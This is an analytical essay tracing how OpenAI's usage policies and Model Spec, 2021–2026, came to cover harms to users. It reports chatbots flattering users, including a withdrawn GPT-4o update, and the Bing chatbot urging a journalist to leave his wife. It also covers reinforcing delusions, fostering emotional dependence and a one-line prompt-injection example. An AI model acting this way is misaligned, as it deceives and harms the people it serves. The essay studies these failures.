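# Why chatbot rules written against misuse overlooked harm to the user

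## Usage policies, behaviour specifications and the person they protect

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that have learned from large amounts of text to reply to what people type. The companies that develop these models publish rules about what people may do with them and how the models should respond. The early rules dealt mainly with users who might hurt others through fraud, malware, weapons or hate. They included much less about harm to the users themselves. A chatbot can flatter someone into a bad decision, take the place of their friends, or help someone in despair hurt themselves.

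Part of the reason may be the kind of document that developers wrote first. A usage policy sets a developer's rules on what customers and users may do with a model, while a behaviour specification describes how the model should respond. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes both.

A usage policy sets rules for customers. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version that takes effect on November 20, 2026, prohibits using the company's services for scams, for breaking into other people's systems, or for promoting or facilitating self-harm, and customers who break these rules may lose access. That penalty limits what such a policy can achieve. OpenAI can shut out a fraudster, but when the model flatters a user, the user has broken no rule, and taking away their access would be a strange remedy. The policy mentions neither sycophancy nor emotional dependence, which is unsurprising,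 since both are largely things a model does and the policy governs people. It does prohibit businesses that build on the model from using it to manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities.

The behaviour specification came later, and its audience is less settled. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), published with the first draft in May 2024, presented it as guidelines for "researchers and AI trainers", the staff and contractors who shape a model's replies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) had an overview for human readers, followed by "direct instructions to the model". In March 2026, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) again named humans as the primary audience. These descriptions are compatible because the specification is written as instructions to the model, and people read it to argue about what those instructions should be.

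OpenAI's 2024 announcement used a shoplifting example to distinguish its usage policies from its behaviour specification. If a shopkeeper asks what methods thieves use, the model should answer. If the asker turns out to be a thief, OpenAI counts that as "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior" and deals with it through the thief's account. In AI policy, misuse means using a model to harm others or break the rules. OpenAI later gave a similar reason for leaving scams and spam mostly out of the specification, saying that the harm depends on what someone does with the text afterwards. This division works well when the harm happens later and elsewhere. Flattery affects the user while they are reading, so it belongs in the behaviour specification. OpenAI published no such specification until May 2024, whereas the changelog of its usage policies goes back to February 2021. The 2024 draft drew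 on documentation that staff were already using, so some internal guidance on model behaviour existed before then.

### How a written rule reaches a model

A published rule affects a chatbot's behaviour only if developers train the model to follow it or enforce it on the conversation from outside the model, and either method can fail.

In 2024, developers trained models to follow their guidelines mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People use the guidelines to compare or rate a model's replies, and training makes the replies they preferred more likely. Developers can also train a model on the text of the rules so that it reasons about them before it answers. OpenAI says one such technique, deliberative alignment, helps but is not a complete solution. It says its models still depart from the specification because training lags behind the text, sometimes teaches the opposite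 of what the company intended, and cannot cover every situation. It adds that a model can give the right answers in training for reasons that lead to wrong answers in other situations.

To find such departures, a developer needs a grader, either a person or a second model, to score replies against the rule. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this, using 596 prompts to test 225 clauses of the specification. Each prompt is a short conversation with a note on what would count as compliance. After the model under test replies, GPT-5 Thinking reads the specification, the conversation and the note, and scores the reply from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the reply passes if the median score is 6 or 7. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89%, and GPT-5.4 Thinking, from March 2026, 87%. Some of the rise is an artefact,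 because the specification changed after the older models finished training. The totals are also unweighted, so failing to keep to a haiku format lowers a model's score as much as failing a suicidal user. The test averages fewer than three prompts per clause.

Filters work outside the model. A classifier, a program that sorts content into categories, checks messages as they pass. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes combining classifiers with human review to block harmful material. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI has also used a router that moves a conversation to a different model when the user shows signs of acute distress.

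OpenAI monitors patterns in what users do, and it treats threats to others differently from self-harm. It explained in *Helping people when they need it most* that users who plan to harm others go to a small review team, which can ban them and, if the threat is serious and imminent, refer them to the police. It was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. For those users, OpenAI's stated aim in *Our commitment to community safety* is to calm the situation and point the person to real-world help. Monitoring also led OpenAI to roll back a version of its o4-mini model in June 2025, less than a week after deploying it, when automated tools detected a rise in flagged content.

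The last route is the release evaluation, a test that gives a rule the most force because failing it can delay or block a model's launch. Guo and Wolfe present their suite as a complement to the safety evaluations that OpenAI has long used to inform release decisions. A rule can therefore be in the specification and have a test in the public suite, and a model that breaks it may still be released.

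### Who asks and who bears the harm

Two questions separate the cases that the rules have to cover: who makes the request, and who suffers for it.

| | Harm falls on someone else | Harm falls on the user |
|---|---|---|
| **The user asks** | A man asks for an email that looks like a bank's, to send to strangers. | A woman asks whether to put her savings into a friend's café, and gets the praise she was hoping for. |
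| **Someone else asks** | Text hidden in a shared document makes a user's assistant send spam to all his contacts. | A shop instructs its chatbot to keep customers from finding out about refunds. |

Fraud and malware belong in the top left cell. Harm to the user who makes the request belongs in the top right cell and is the subject of this dispute. In the other three cells, the developer can identify one person who wronged another. In the top right cell, the person who makes the request is also the person harmed, and the only others involved are the model and its developer.

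Not every harm to a user who asks is of this kind. If someone asks for a safe dose of a medicine and gets a wrong number, the model has made a mistake and he did not get what he wanted. The café investor got what she wanted, which makes her case hard to place in the usual lists of risks. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* has three categories: misaligned goals, execution errors, and harmful instructions. It lists requests for help with self-harm and requests for help with violence under harmful instructions, so this category spans the whole top row of the grid. This works for explicit requests, because the model should decline both, but the café investor gave no harmful instruction. Her case might count as a misaligned goal, since the model pursued her approval and not her interests, although OpenAI's own examples of that category are misunderstood tasks and assistants that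 a third party has fooled.

Surveys of AI risk also have difficulty classifying harm to the user. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The heading closest to emotional dependence, "Risks to human autonomy", comes under systemic risks, next to effects on the labour market.

### Three ways of asking for what does harm

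OpenAI's 2026 account of its approach contains a useful test of a rule. One reader should be able to take a realistic prompt and write an answer that a second reader recognises as clearly following or breaking the rule. How easily rules against harm to the user pass this test depends on how the user asks.

The easiest case is an explicit request, as when someone in despair asks a chatbot for help to harm himself. A rule writer can require the model to withhold that help, respond with support and point to a crisis service, and two readers of the transcript would nearly always agree on whether it had. Some cases are still difficult. People in danger often speak indirectly, and OpenAI's October 2025 version extends the rule to conversations whose context strongly suggests a risk to the user's life. A nurse or a novelist may also ask about the same subject for good reasons. But the rule governs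 one message and one reply, and the transcript usually contains everything needed to judge the reply.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. Users encourage it without asking for it in words, by stating their opinion before the question, rating warm replies highly and returning to the chatbot that agreed with them. Their ratings can then become training data. If people on average prefer agreement, reinforcement learning will train the model to agree even though the rule forbids it, and the training may well have more effect than the rule.

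A ban is also hard to word, because praise is often deserved. The café may be a sound investment, and then an encouraging reply would be honest advice. Whether a reply is sycophantic depends on how it compares with the one the model would have given if the user had not revealed what she hoped to hear. OpenAI uses this comparison in its rule that the facts in an answer to a factual question should not change with the question's phrasing. A tester can check this by asking the question twice with opposite opinions attached. Questions about a poem or a marriage have no agreed answer to compare against, so OpenAI uses a metaphor instead, that the model should be a firm sounding board and not a sponge. Reasonable readers will disagree about which of the two a given reply resembles.

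Emotional dependence is reliance on a chatbot for emotional support that crowds out other people or is hard for the user to stop. OpenAI describes it as a relationship that "undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". The user brings this about through habit. If he writes one evening that he is lonely and the chatbot answers kindly, no sensible rule would forbid the exchange, and OpenAI's own example of a good reply to a lonely user is a kind one. After two hundred such evenings he may have stopped calling his friends, even though a reader would not mark any single exchange as out of bounds.

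The evidence of harm is mostly in the rest of the user's life, which the model has no record of. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can rely only on what is observable in the current interaction, and in very long conversations ChatGPT drops material to make room, favouring the newest. In October 2025 OpenAI forbade certain replies, such as claims of a special bond or hints that friends do not understand. These rules are useful, but a person could come to depend on a chatbot that never breaks them. Tests have the same limitation. Guo and Wolfe use short conversations and list longer ones among their next steps. The specification covers only the model, so it leaves out product features such as memory, which lets a chatbot carry details from one conversation to the next.

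A rule against dependence itself would probably have to constrain what the developer optimises for. OpenAI commits, for example, to optimising replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good. But a reader could not tell from a transcript whether OpenAI keeps that commitment.

### Three explanations and where they part

One explanation for the gap is that the rule writers started with an adversary and what he might attack, as security engineers do in threat modelling, and so overlooked harms that involve no adversary. A second is that developers considered these harms but held back from restricting chatbots out of respect for consent, believing that an adult who asks should get an answer. A third is that people in the field foresaw the harms, but developers launched their models without tests that could have stopped a launch over them.

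The explanations differ most clearly on what developers knew. The attacker explanation holds only if developers overlooked the harms, while the other two hold only if developers were aware of them. Dated documents can settle much of this. If a company's researchers were measuring sycophancy before its chatbot launched, ignorance poorly explains why no rule or test followed.

The consent explanation can justify the gap, as well as explain it, only if a request amounts to valid consent, which is agreement by someone who is capable, informed and free to refuse. Children raise the question of capacity most sharply, and OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. For adults, the rules are closer to the reverse of what one would expect if respect for consent had driven them. OpenAI refuses the explicit request most firmly,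 though it looks most like agreement. Emotional dependence involves no moment of agreement, yet OpenAI's specification got a section on it only in October 2025.

It matters to all three whether protective rules help the people they restrict. If refusals push a distressed person away from a conversation that was doing some good, then having few protective rules was more defensible than it looks. OpenAI seems aware of this risk, since it instructs its model never to change the subject or end the conversation when a user talks about mental health.

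The explanations also differ on whether a user who harms himself has misused the product. The usage policies prohibit facilitating self-harm, so a suicidal user who gets such help from the model may himself be in breach. In its monitoring, though, OpenAI treats the same user as someone to support. If he broke the rules, they already covered him and the failure was in enforcing them, but if the rules should have protected him, the obligation was the developer's and a usage policy was the wrong place to look for it.

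## What the rules said about harm to the user, 2021 to 2026

Developers' published rules addressed some harms to the user years before others, so the claim that they left these harms out is only partly true. OpenAI prohibited self-harm content in November 2021, a year before it released ChatGPT, and its rules have covered the subject ever since. The claim is much closer to the truth for sycophancy, since OpenAI published no rule against it until February 2025. OpenAI restricted companion chatbots when outside developers were building them on GPT-3, an early language model, but gave up much of that control in 2022. It did not publish a rule on how its own model should treat a user who depends on it emotionally until October 2025.

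### Chatbots before ChatGPT

In 2021 OpenAI had no public chatbot. Other companies built products on its API, which lets outside software send text to a model and get a reply. OpenAI reviewed these products before they went live, so its rules could limit which kinds of products launched on its API as well as what text they produced.

The rules for chatbots were strict enough to annoy people. *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, begins with a developer whose application had stopped being allowed halfway through the work. The thread is undated, but its participants discuss GPT-3 and OpenAI's approval of applications, so the main exchange dates from before November 2022. One reply quotes OpenAI's documentation, which listed five risks: false information on urgent matters such as health, discriminatory attitudes, individual distress, incitement to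 violence, and physical damage. Individual distress included outputs that encourage "self-destructive behavior (like gambling, substance abuse, or self-harm)" or that damage a person's self-esteem.

The harms on this list can occur without a malicious user. Someone who asks whether he is having a medical emergency and gets a wrong answer suffers harm that nobody intended, and the entry on distress is about what the system might do to the person typing. OpenAI responded by requiring chatbots to have "a clear business or user-value purpose". According to an answer on the same forum, a developer could not build an open-ended conversational AI because the risk was too high that people would become attached to it, misuse it, or use it for medical or legal matters. That answer may paraphrase the guidelines rather than quote them, but it lists attachment first.

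The developer who started the thread was unconvinced. He wrote that "non-platonic responses" were among the main things OpenAI banned, and that none of the five risks explained that ban. He guessed that the company wanted to avoid bad publicity. Attachment is a better reason for the ban than he allowed, but he may have been partly right about publicity, since OpenAI later listed protection from reputational harm among the goals of its Model Spec.

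When OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list for its API in November 2021, it also published nine categories of content that users must not knowingly generate: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult content, political content, spam, deception and malware. The self-harm entry covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm" and included eating disorders. It is the only one of the nine in which the person asking is also the person most likely to be hurt, but it was written like the others, as a ban on users producing a certain kind of text. Read literally, "depicts" would have stopped a novelist from writing about a character's suicide, but none of the nine categories would have covered a chatbot that gradually wore down a lonely man's will to see his friends.

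OpenAI released these categories together with a free content filter and was testing separate filters for particular categories. The list seems to have closely followed what a filter could do. OpenAI said it prohibited adult content, among other types, because its system was "not currently able to reliably discern harmful from acceptable use", and that it meant to allow some of this material once the filters improved.

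### The changes of 2022

OpenAI ended the reviews in 2022, according to the changelog of its usage policies. In March the company reorganised the policies around "App Review", and in June around categories of application with requirements for each. On October 25 it stopped making developers wait for approval and moved to what it called an outcomes-based approach. On November 9 it stopped requiring them to register applications, and said it would instead look for violations with a mix of automated and manual monitoring. ChatGPT came out three weeks later.

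The changelog does not record whether OpenAI lifted its restrictions on companion chatbots that autumn, but it does show that OpenAI gave up its main means of enforcing them. A reviewer can reject an application for a virtual girlfriend without reading any transcripts, whereas a monitor has to notice a violation in the traffic, and a user's attachment to a chatbot does not look like a violation on any particular day. ChatGPT was itself an open-ended conversational product, the kind that the forum answer had ruled out for everyone else.

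OpenAI also had written guidelines for ChatGPT's behaviour, dated July 2022, which it updated that December and made public in February 2023. Kopytoff (2023), in *‘I can’t answer that’*, reported for *Fortune* that the model was to decline inappropriate requests, such as those for content that promotes hate based on a protected characteristic or that "promotes or glorifies violence". He did not quote an entry on self-harm, but the wording on violence matches the November 2021 list exactly, so the self-harm entry had probably been carried over too. On "culture war" topics such as abortion, the model was to describe other people's arguments and avoid judging.

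The same article described a different kind of failure. The Bing chatbot from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, ran on OpenAI's technology and had told a *New York Times* journalist that his wife did not love him and that he should be with the chatbot instead. OpenAI had once forbidden its customers' chatbots to give non-platonic replies, but the passages Kopytoff quoted from the ChatGPT guidelines did not address them.

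OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a system card, a report on a model's risks and the developer's measures against them. The card listed advice or encouragement for self-harm first among its examples of harmful content, before harassment and the planning of attacks. Its section on overreliance was about users who trust the model too much and so miss its mistakes. That differs from relying on a chatbot for company, which can happen even when the user has every fact right.

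When OpenAI rewrote its usage policies in January 2024, it told users not to use the service to harm themselves or others. This recognised the user as a possible victim, but only of his own conduct. The rewrite also introduced a rule on companions. *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024) reports that the company split its prohibitions into a universal list, a list for people who build on its models, and a list for the GPT Store, where users share customised versions of ChatGPT. The store's list banned GPTs aimed at "fostering romantic companionship", along with profanity in a GPT's name and graphic violence in its logo. As Bai describes it, the companion rule covered what OpenAI would display in its store and did not stop a company from building a companion on the API.

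The ban did not last in the policy either. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the separate lists with one set of rules for all its products. Neither that text nor the version that takes effect on November 20, 2026 mentions romantic companionship. Both prohibit "suicide, self-harm, or disordered eating promotion or facilitation" in a list that also includes threats, harassment and weapons. They drop the earlier word "depicts", which leaves novelists free to portray these subjects, and add "facilitation".

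OpenAI's 2025 text prohibited providing advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, without a professional's involvement. The 2026 text prohibits building or offering tools that give such advice to others. The old rule arguably covered someone asking about their own illness, but the new one clearly does not. The 2026 text also has more on teenagers, including a separate list that covers unhealthy dieting, dangerous challenges and sexual or violent roleplay.

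### The Model Spec from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's first draft of the Model Spec, in May 2024, divided its guidance into objectives, rules and defaults. Objectives gave general direction. Developers and users could override defaults but not rules. The rules covered self-harm in a single sentence, "The assistant must not encourage or enable self-harm", with a pointer to further guidance among the defaults. That sentence had no heading of its own and came at the end of a rule called "Don't provide information hazards", after the guidance on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Copyright, privacy and material unsuitable for the workplace each had a heading.

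An information hazard is knowledge that does damage when it spreads, and the remedy is to withhold it. The concept fits an explicit request for a method but fits the word "encourage" poorly, because a chatbot can encourage a despairing person without telling them anything new.

The draft's fuller guidance was a default on mental health, which said the model should give users space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources where they apply, and "not change or quit the conversation". Adam Raine's parents, who are suing OpenAI over their teenage son's death by suicide, read this as a retreat from the earlier instruction to decline. The draft still banned the model from helping users harm themselves.

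The May 2024 draft had no rule against sycophancy, and some of its defaults pushed the model toward it. One, headed "Don't try to change anyone's mind", asked the model to inform users without influencing them, while making them feel heard and their opinions respected. If the facts conflicted with that aim, the model should still present them and then acknowledge that users can believe whatever they want. OpenAI also compared the model to a "talented, high-integrity employee" and the ChatGPT user to its manager. An employee with high integrity gives a manager bad news, but employees are also known to flatter their bosses, and the draft did not warn against that. Its defaults on accuracy and uncertainty would have ruled out changing a fact to please someone, but they would have done little for the woman who wanted praise for her café investment.

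Even the draft's example of a conflict between assisting the user and benefiting humanity involved a third party. In it, a user asks for something that might harm "another human".

The second version, dated February 12, 2025, was a large revision. OpenAI (2025) listed preventing "serious harm to users or others" among its goals, naming users first. Self-harm got its own rule, separate from weapons. *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0*, a long commentary on this version, lists the rule as "Do not encourage self-harm".

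The February version also contains OpenAI's first published rule against sycophancy, under the heading "Don't be sycophantic" in a part called "Seek the truth together". About ten weeks later, in late April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users. OpenAI had published a further version of the specification, dated April 11, two weeks before the update. The rule was therefore not a response to that failure, and a missing rule cannot have caused it.

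OpenAI's examples changed more slowly than its rules. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, its post about the February version, the company wrote that no idea was off limits for discussion so long as the model was not causing significant harm "to the user or others", and gave terrorism as the example. The specification's overview still illustrated the conflict between helpfulness and safety with a user who wants help harming another person.

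The February version also ranked its instructions by authority. The highest level, which neither developers nor users could override, was mostly for behaviour that might contribute to catastrophe, cause direct physical harm, break the law or undermine the ranking itself. OpenAI preferred to put as much as possible at the lowest level, which users could override through context alone, partly, it said, to avoid "being paternalistic". The description of the highest level easily covers self-harm but not flattery or loneliness, neither of which causes direct physical harm.

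On October 27, 2025, OpenAI added a section to the specification called "Respect real-world ties". According to the release notes, it discourages language or behaviour that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the model, with examples covering emotional closeness, relationship advice and loneliness. OpenAI put the section at the root level, the new name for the top of the ranking, and wrote that it applies even if someone sees the model as a kind of companion. So on paper, a company that builds a companion app on OpenAI's models cannot instruct the model to make users dependent on it. This is the closest the specification comes to the limits on chatbots of the GPT-3 years, though it governs replies and cannot keep a whole product off the market as those limits could.

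The same update extended the section on self-harm to signs of delusions and mania. The model should acknowledge a user's feelings without reinforcing baseless beliefs. This overlaps with the rule against sycophancy, since agreeing with a delusion is a particularly dangerous form of it. On October 3, more than three weeks before the update, OpenAI had changed GPT-5 Instant to recognise distress better, with guidance from mental health experts. The dates in the specification are therefore publication dates, and OpenAI may have started training for some of these rules earlier.

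The October version of OpenAI's specification opens with "red-line" principles, which say that its models must never facilitate harms including violence, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, child abuse and mass surveillance. Self-harm is not on that list, although the rule against it is strict. A separate principle prohibits uses that manipulate people or undermine human autonomy, in a sentence about targeted exclusion and civic processes. OpenAI's new usage policies took effect two days after this version and contained nothing on emotional dependence, which the company had evidently left to the specification.

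OpenAI introduced its rules for users under 18 on December 18, 2025. It had prepared for them in September by adding a "system" level of authority just below the root, which lets it vary rules by user characteristics such as age. Under the new principles, the model should refuse to take part in self-harm, in sexual or violent roleplay in which a teenager plays a part, and in any effort to conceal harm. When there is a credible risk, it should put prevention and early intervention first and encourage the teenager to involve parents or other trusted adults. One of the four commitments behind these principles puts teenagers' safety ahead of other goals when they conflict. The adult rules contain no such general priority. In August 2026, OpenAI added guidance on how the model should relate to teenagers and clarified how the model should handle false or unsupported premises from any user.

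OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the newest version, dated October 29, 2026, which is reorganised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Two changes bear on harm to the user. According to Infobae's Spanish-language news report *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the specification now has a section on using context, memory and personalisation proportionately and under the user's control. It also lets a user ask for a particular perspective, but forbids the model to infer that preference only from what it thinks the person wants to hear.

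That second rule is in tension with another change. OpenAI removed most of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that a model should adapt the way it answers to each user's preferences, as shown by feedback and context. The model is therefore meant to learn how a user likes to be spoken to without learning to tell him what he wants to hear. The distinction is sensible, but tone also conveys approval, and a model that learns that a user responds to warmth may end up praising his plans.

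Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the previous version in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have answers nobody would dispute, so they don't teach the model or the reader what to do in a hard case. This matters more for sycophancy than for most rules, because the hard cases are the ones where praise might be deserved.

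On the day the new version appeared, OpenAI also changed GPT-6 in ChatGPT to "reduce overly flattering language", according to the copy of its notes in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. This was twenty months after OpenAI's first rule against sycophancy. The change covered free users, subscribers to the cheaper Go plan and signed-out users. On the Plus and Pro plans, it applied only to the model that takes over when a subscriber hits the message limit.

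### The order in which the harms appear

All the documents in the table are OpenAI's, and "none" means that the document has no rule on that harm.

| Document | Date | Self-harm | Sycophancy | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot guidelines for the API | GPT-3 period, before November 2022 | An example of "individual distress" | None among the listed risks | Limits on a chatbot's purpose; no non-platonic replies |
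| Content categories for the API | November 2021 | No content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" it | None | None |
| ChatGPT guidelines | July 2022, updated December | Probably among the content to decline | None reported | None reported |
| Usage policies | January 2024 | Users must not harm themselves or others | None | No romantic companions in the GPT Store |
| Model Spec | May 2024 | "must not encourage or enable", under information hazards | None | None |
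| Model Spec | February 2025 | A separate rule | First rule | None |
| Model Spec | October 2025 | Extended to delusions and mania | Rule kept | First rule, at root level |
| Usage policies | October 2025 | No "promotion or facilitation" | None | None |
| Model Spec | December 2025 | For teenagers, prevention and involving adults | No change announced | For teenagers, support from people offline |
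| Model Spec | August 2026 | No change announced | Guidance on false premises | Guidance on how the model relates to teenagers |
| Model Spec | October 2026 | No change announced | No inferring a viewpoint from what the user wants to hear | Guidance on memory and personalisation |
| Usage policies | November 2026 | Same words as in October 2025 | None | None |

Self-harm entered the rules early, as a type of content that a filter can look for in one piece of text. The first rule against sycophancy came more than three years after the November 2021 categories, and the first on how the model itself should treat a dependent user came almost four years after them. OpenAI's earlier limits on companion chatbots applied to what its customers could build. A single reply rarely proves sycophancy or dependence, so a filter would have had little to look for. Apart from the companion chatbot limits,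 the harms entered the rules roughly in order of how easily a machine can detect them.

This explains the usage policies better than it explains the first Model Spec, which was full of instructions that no filter could check. OpenAI asked the model to "encourage fairness and kindness" and to take the strongest case for each side of an argument seriously. An instruction not to flatter people would have been no harder to write or test. Difficulty of measurement was therefore probably not the only reason the May 2024 draft left out sycophancy.

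The column on dependence also has entries at the top and the bottom, with little between them. OpenAI, or at least the people who answered its developers' questions, had thought about users becoming attached to chatbots before ChatGPT existed. They dealt with this by limiting what a chatbot could be for, which did not require detecting attachment. Once OpenAI moved to monitoring, its rules worked only for the harms that monitoring could find. The GPT Store ban was a narrow, partial exception.

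The wording on self-harm also changed. In 2021 it described text that users must not generate, and in May 2024 it described help that the model must not give. By October 2025 the model was supposed to notice a user's state of mind, and by December it was supposed to help prevent harm to teenagers and involve the adults around them. The usage policies still treated self-harm as something a user might promote or facilitate.

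### Other developers

OpenAI's usage policies are fairly typical of the industry in this respect. Kevin Klyman's 2024 paper *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* collected the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Developers varied widely in how many restrictions they imposed and of what kind. The count is now out of date, since several of the largest developers have rewritten their policies. Because Klyman counted restrictions on use, even a thorough survey of this kind would be a poor place to look for sycophancy, which is a behavior of the model.

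Meta and Google classify self-harm much as OpenAI does. Meta's policy for its Llama models lists it with illegal weapons and drugs among activities that risk death or bodily harm. Google's policy of December 2024 forbids content that facilitates self-harm and lists this rule next to those on violent extremism and terrorism. The policy of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was revised in September 2025 and puts self-harm under a heading for psychologically or emotionally harmful content, which describes the danger better than "information hazard" does. None of the three policies has a rule against sycophancy.

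Anthropic's equivalent of a behaviour specification is a document it calls a constitution. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* likened OpenAI's reorganisation of October 2026 to it. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid sycophancy and to avoid fostering reliance on itself where that is not in the person's real interest. Like OpenAI, Anthropic addresses self-harm in its rules for customers, and flattery and reliance in its instructions to the model. Meta and Google also publish rules for users, but neither has published a behaviour specification of comparable scope, so outsiders have much less evidence of what those companies want their models to do when a user asks for reassurance.

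## The view that the rules were written against a malicious user

According to this view, the people who wrote the early rules pictured a user who wanted to hurt somebody else, and they wrote sensible rules against him. Their way of working never led them to ask about flattery or dependence, so they could overlook both without deciding that either was unimportant.

That way of working comes from computer security. To build a threat model, an analyst lists what needs protecting, asks who might attack it and what they are capable of, traces the routes they could take, and puts a defence on each one. Engineers who design aircraft or medical devices often begin with a hazard analysis instead. They list the losses they want to prevent, work back to the conditions that could lead to each one, and add controls against those conditions, whether they arise from malice, a tired pilot, or equipment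 working exactly as designed.

### One request, two methods

Suppose a man writes to a chatbot at three in the morning. He has hardly slept for a week and feels better than he ever has. His sister wants him to see a doctor, but he believes he is close to a discovery in physics that only the chatbot understands. He asks for help writing a resignation letter.

An analyst with a threat model asks who might be attacking whom. When a man asks a chatbot to write his resignation letter, she considers him only as a possible attacker. The letter contains no malware or dangerous instructions and defrauds nobody. She might wonder whether he is impersonating a colleague in order to resign on the colleague's behalf, but once she has ruled that out, she has no reason to object, and the model writes him a good letter.

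An analyst doing a hazard analysis begins with what the man could lose, including his income, his health and his sister's trust. Then she asks how the chatbot might contribute. It could praise his discovery, agree that his sister doesn't understand him, or keep him up until morning. She would want the model to notice that he hasn't slept for a week, avoid endorsing the theory and suggest that the letter can wait. She would also check whether the developer trains the model on ratings from users who like agreement, and whether any test covers conversations that last for weeks. She can ask all of this even if the man has done nothing wrong.

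Hazard analysis has problems too, because people can lose something by almost any decision and the analyst must choose which losses count. A man who has thought carefully about resigning, for example, will resent a chatbot's questions about his sleep. A security analyst could also include harm to the user in a threat model by treating the chatbot as the adversary. So the claim is only that starting from an attacker makes some harms easy to miss. Evidence is needed to establish whether developers did start there.

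### Where the frame came from

One likely source is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a report that OpenAI helped to produce before it had a product to sell. The report presents the findings of a workshop at Oxford, where experts on AI safety met specialists in drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. It considers only scenarios in which a person or group uses AI, or tampers with somebody else's, to threaten the security of others. That scope excludes users who harm themselves and chatbots that harm users without anyone intending it.

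Brundage and colleagues deliberately focused on malicious use because earlier work on AI and society had paid more attention to unintentional harms such as algorithmic bias, and AI safety researchers were already studying unintended harm. A careful reader in 2018 would not have concluded that malicious use was the only way AI could cause harm. But the report also recommended that AI researchers adopt practices from computer security, including red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Security analysts' habits plausibly reached AI companies this way.

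Four years later, OpenAI described its own rules in similar terms. The first author of its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) was Miles Brundage, who had led the 2018 report and had since joined the company. The paper traces OpenAI's research on misuse back to that report. It describes the company's guidelines and detection systems as "initially oriented towards risks that we anticipated", such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, a model that writes code.

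These expectations also influenced the safeguards. Past influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles by hand, so OpenAI capped the length of the text its models could generate. A pilot study then found that the caps had little effect on policy violations, and the company began to suspect that short posts were the greater risk.

OpenAI published all this because its customers had surprised it. It had stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3, often in ways it had not anticipated or had not expected to be so common, such as spam for dubious medical products and roleplay of racist fantasies. The company deserves some credit for revising its list in response, but the additions were further kinds of misuse, as one would expect from a search for bad actors. Such a search would not find a lonely user who talks to GPT-3 for six hours.

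OpenAI's discussion of safety and usefulness may show more about how the company saw its users. It argued that the two often go together, noting that developers overwhelmingly preferred its InstructGPT models, which it had trained to follow users' intentions. As an example of the two conflicting, it said that automated copywriting might benefit the people who use it but make the information available to everyone else worse. In both cases OpenAI treated users' preferences as a fair guide to their interests, and the harm it identified was to society. That assumption doesn't hold for sycophancy, because users prefer the replies that harm them.

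The post was about selling access through an API, and OpenAI noted that the "user" might be a developer or the person using the developer's application. A company that sells directly to software developers has good reason to worry about what they will do to other people. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT to the public until almost nine months later.

Social media companies had been writing rules on self-harm for much longer. *Suicide and Self-Harm* (Stamos, 2026), a lecture for a Stanford course on trust and safety, describes how Instagram, Tumblr and Pinterest banned content glorifying eating disorders in 2012 and made it harder to find. Instagram blocked searches on 17 hashtags and announced that it would disable accounts that encouraged self-harm. These rules treat the person who posts as the source of the danger and the people who see the post as those at risk. Stamos does not give this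 as the platforms' reason, although he separately describes a contagion effect, in which exposure to suicide-related content makes suicidal behaviour more likely. He judges the 2012 changes mostly ineffective. Users respelled the tags, and he cites a 2016 study by Stevie Chancellor and colleagues that counted 107 variants of one of them.

The platforms also tried to reach the person in danger. Google put a helpline at the top of some searches in 2010, the 2012 bans came with links to support, and in 2017 Facebook added algorithms to screen for users at risk and raise alerts. AI developers could therefore have copied either the bans or the outreach. OpenAI's content categories of November 2021 look more like the bans, since they forbade even text that depicts self-harm. Such a rule makes sense for posts that strangers will see, but a chatbot's reply usually has one reader, who asked for it.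 OpenAI may have borrowed from the platforms, which is a guess, but a reasonable one because the rules are so similar.

### What the safety systems looked for

In early 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT came out, OpenAI was still looking mainly for wrongdoers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a *New York Times* investigation. They found that the company's investigations team was looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law requires, child exploitation material. It was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

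OpenAI therefore learned about the problem from users' emails, even though it had the conversations on its own servers. In March 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders began to receive emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the reporters that these messages got the new behaviour "on our radar".

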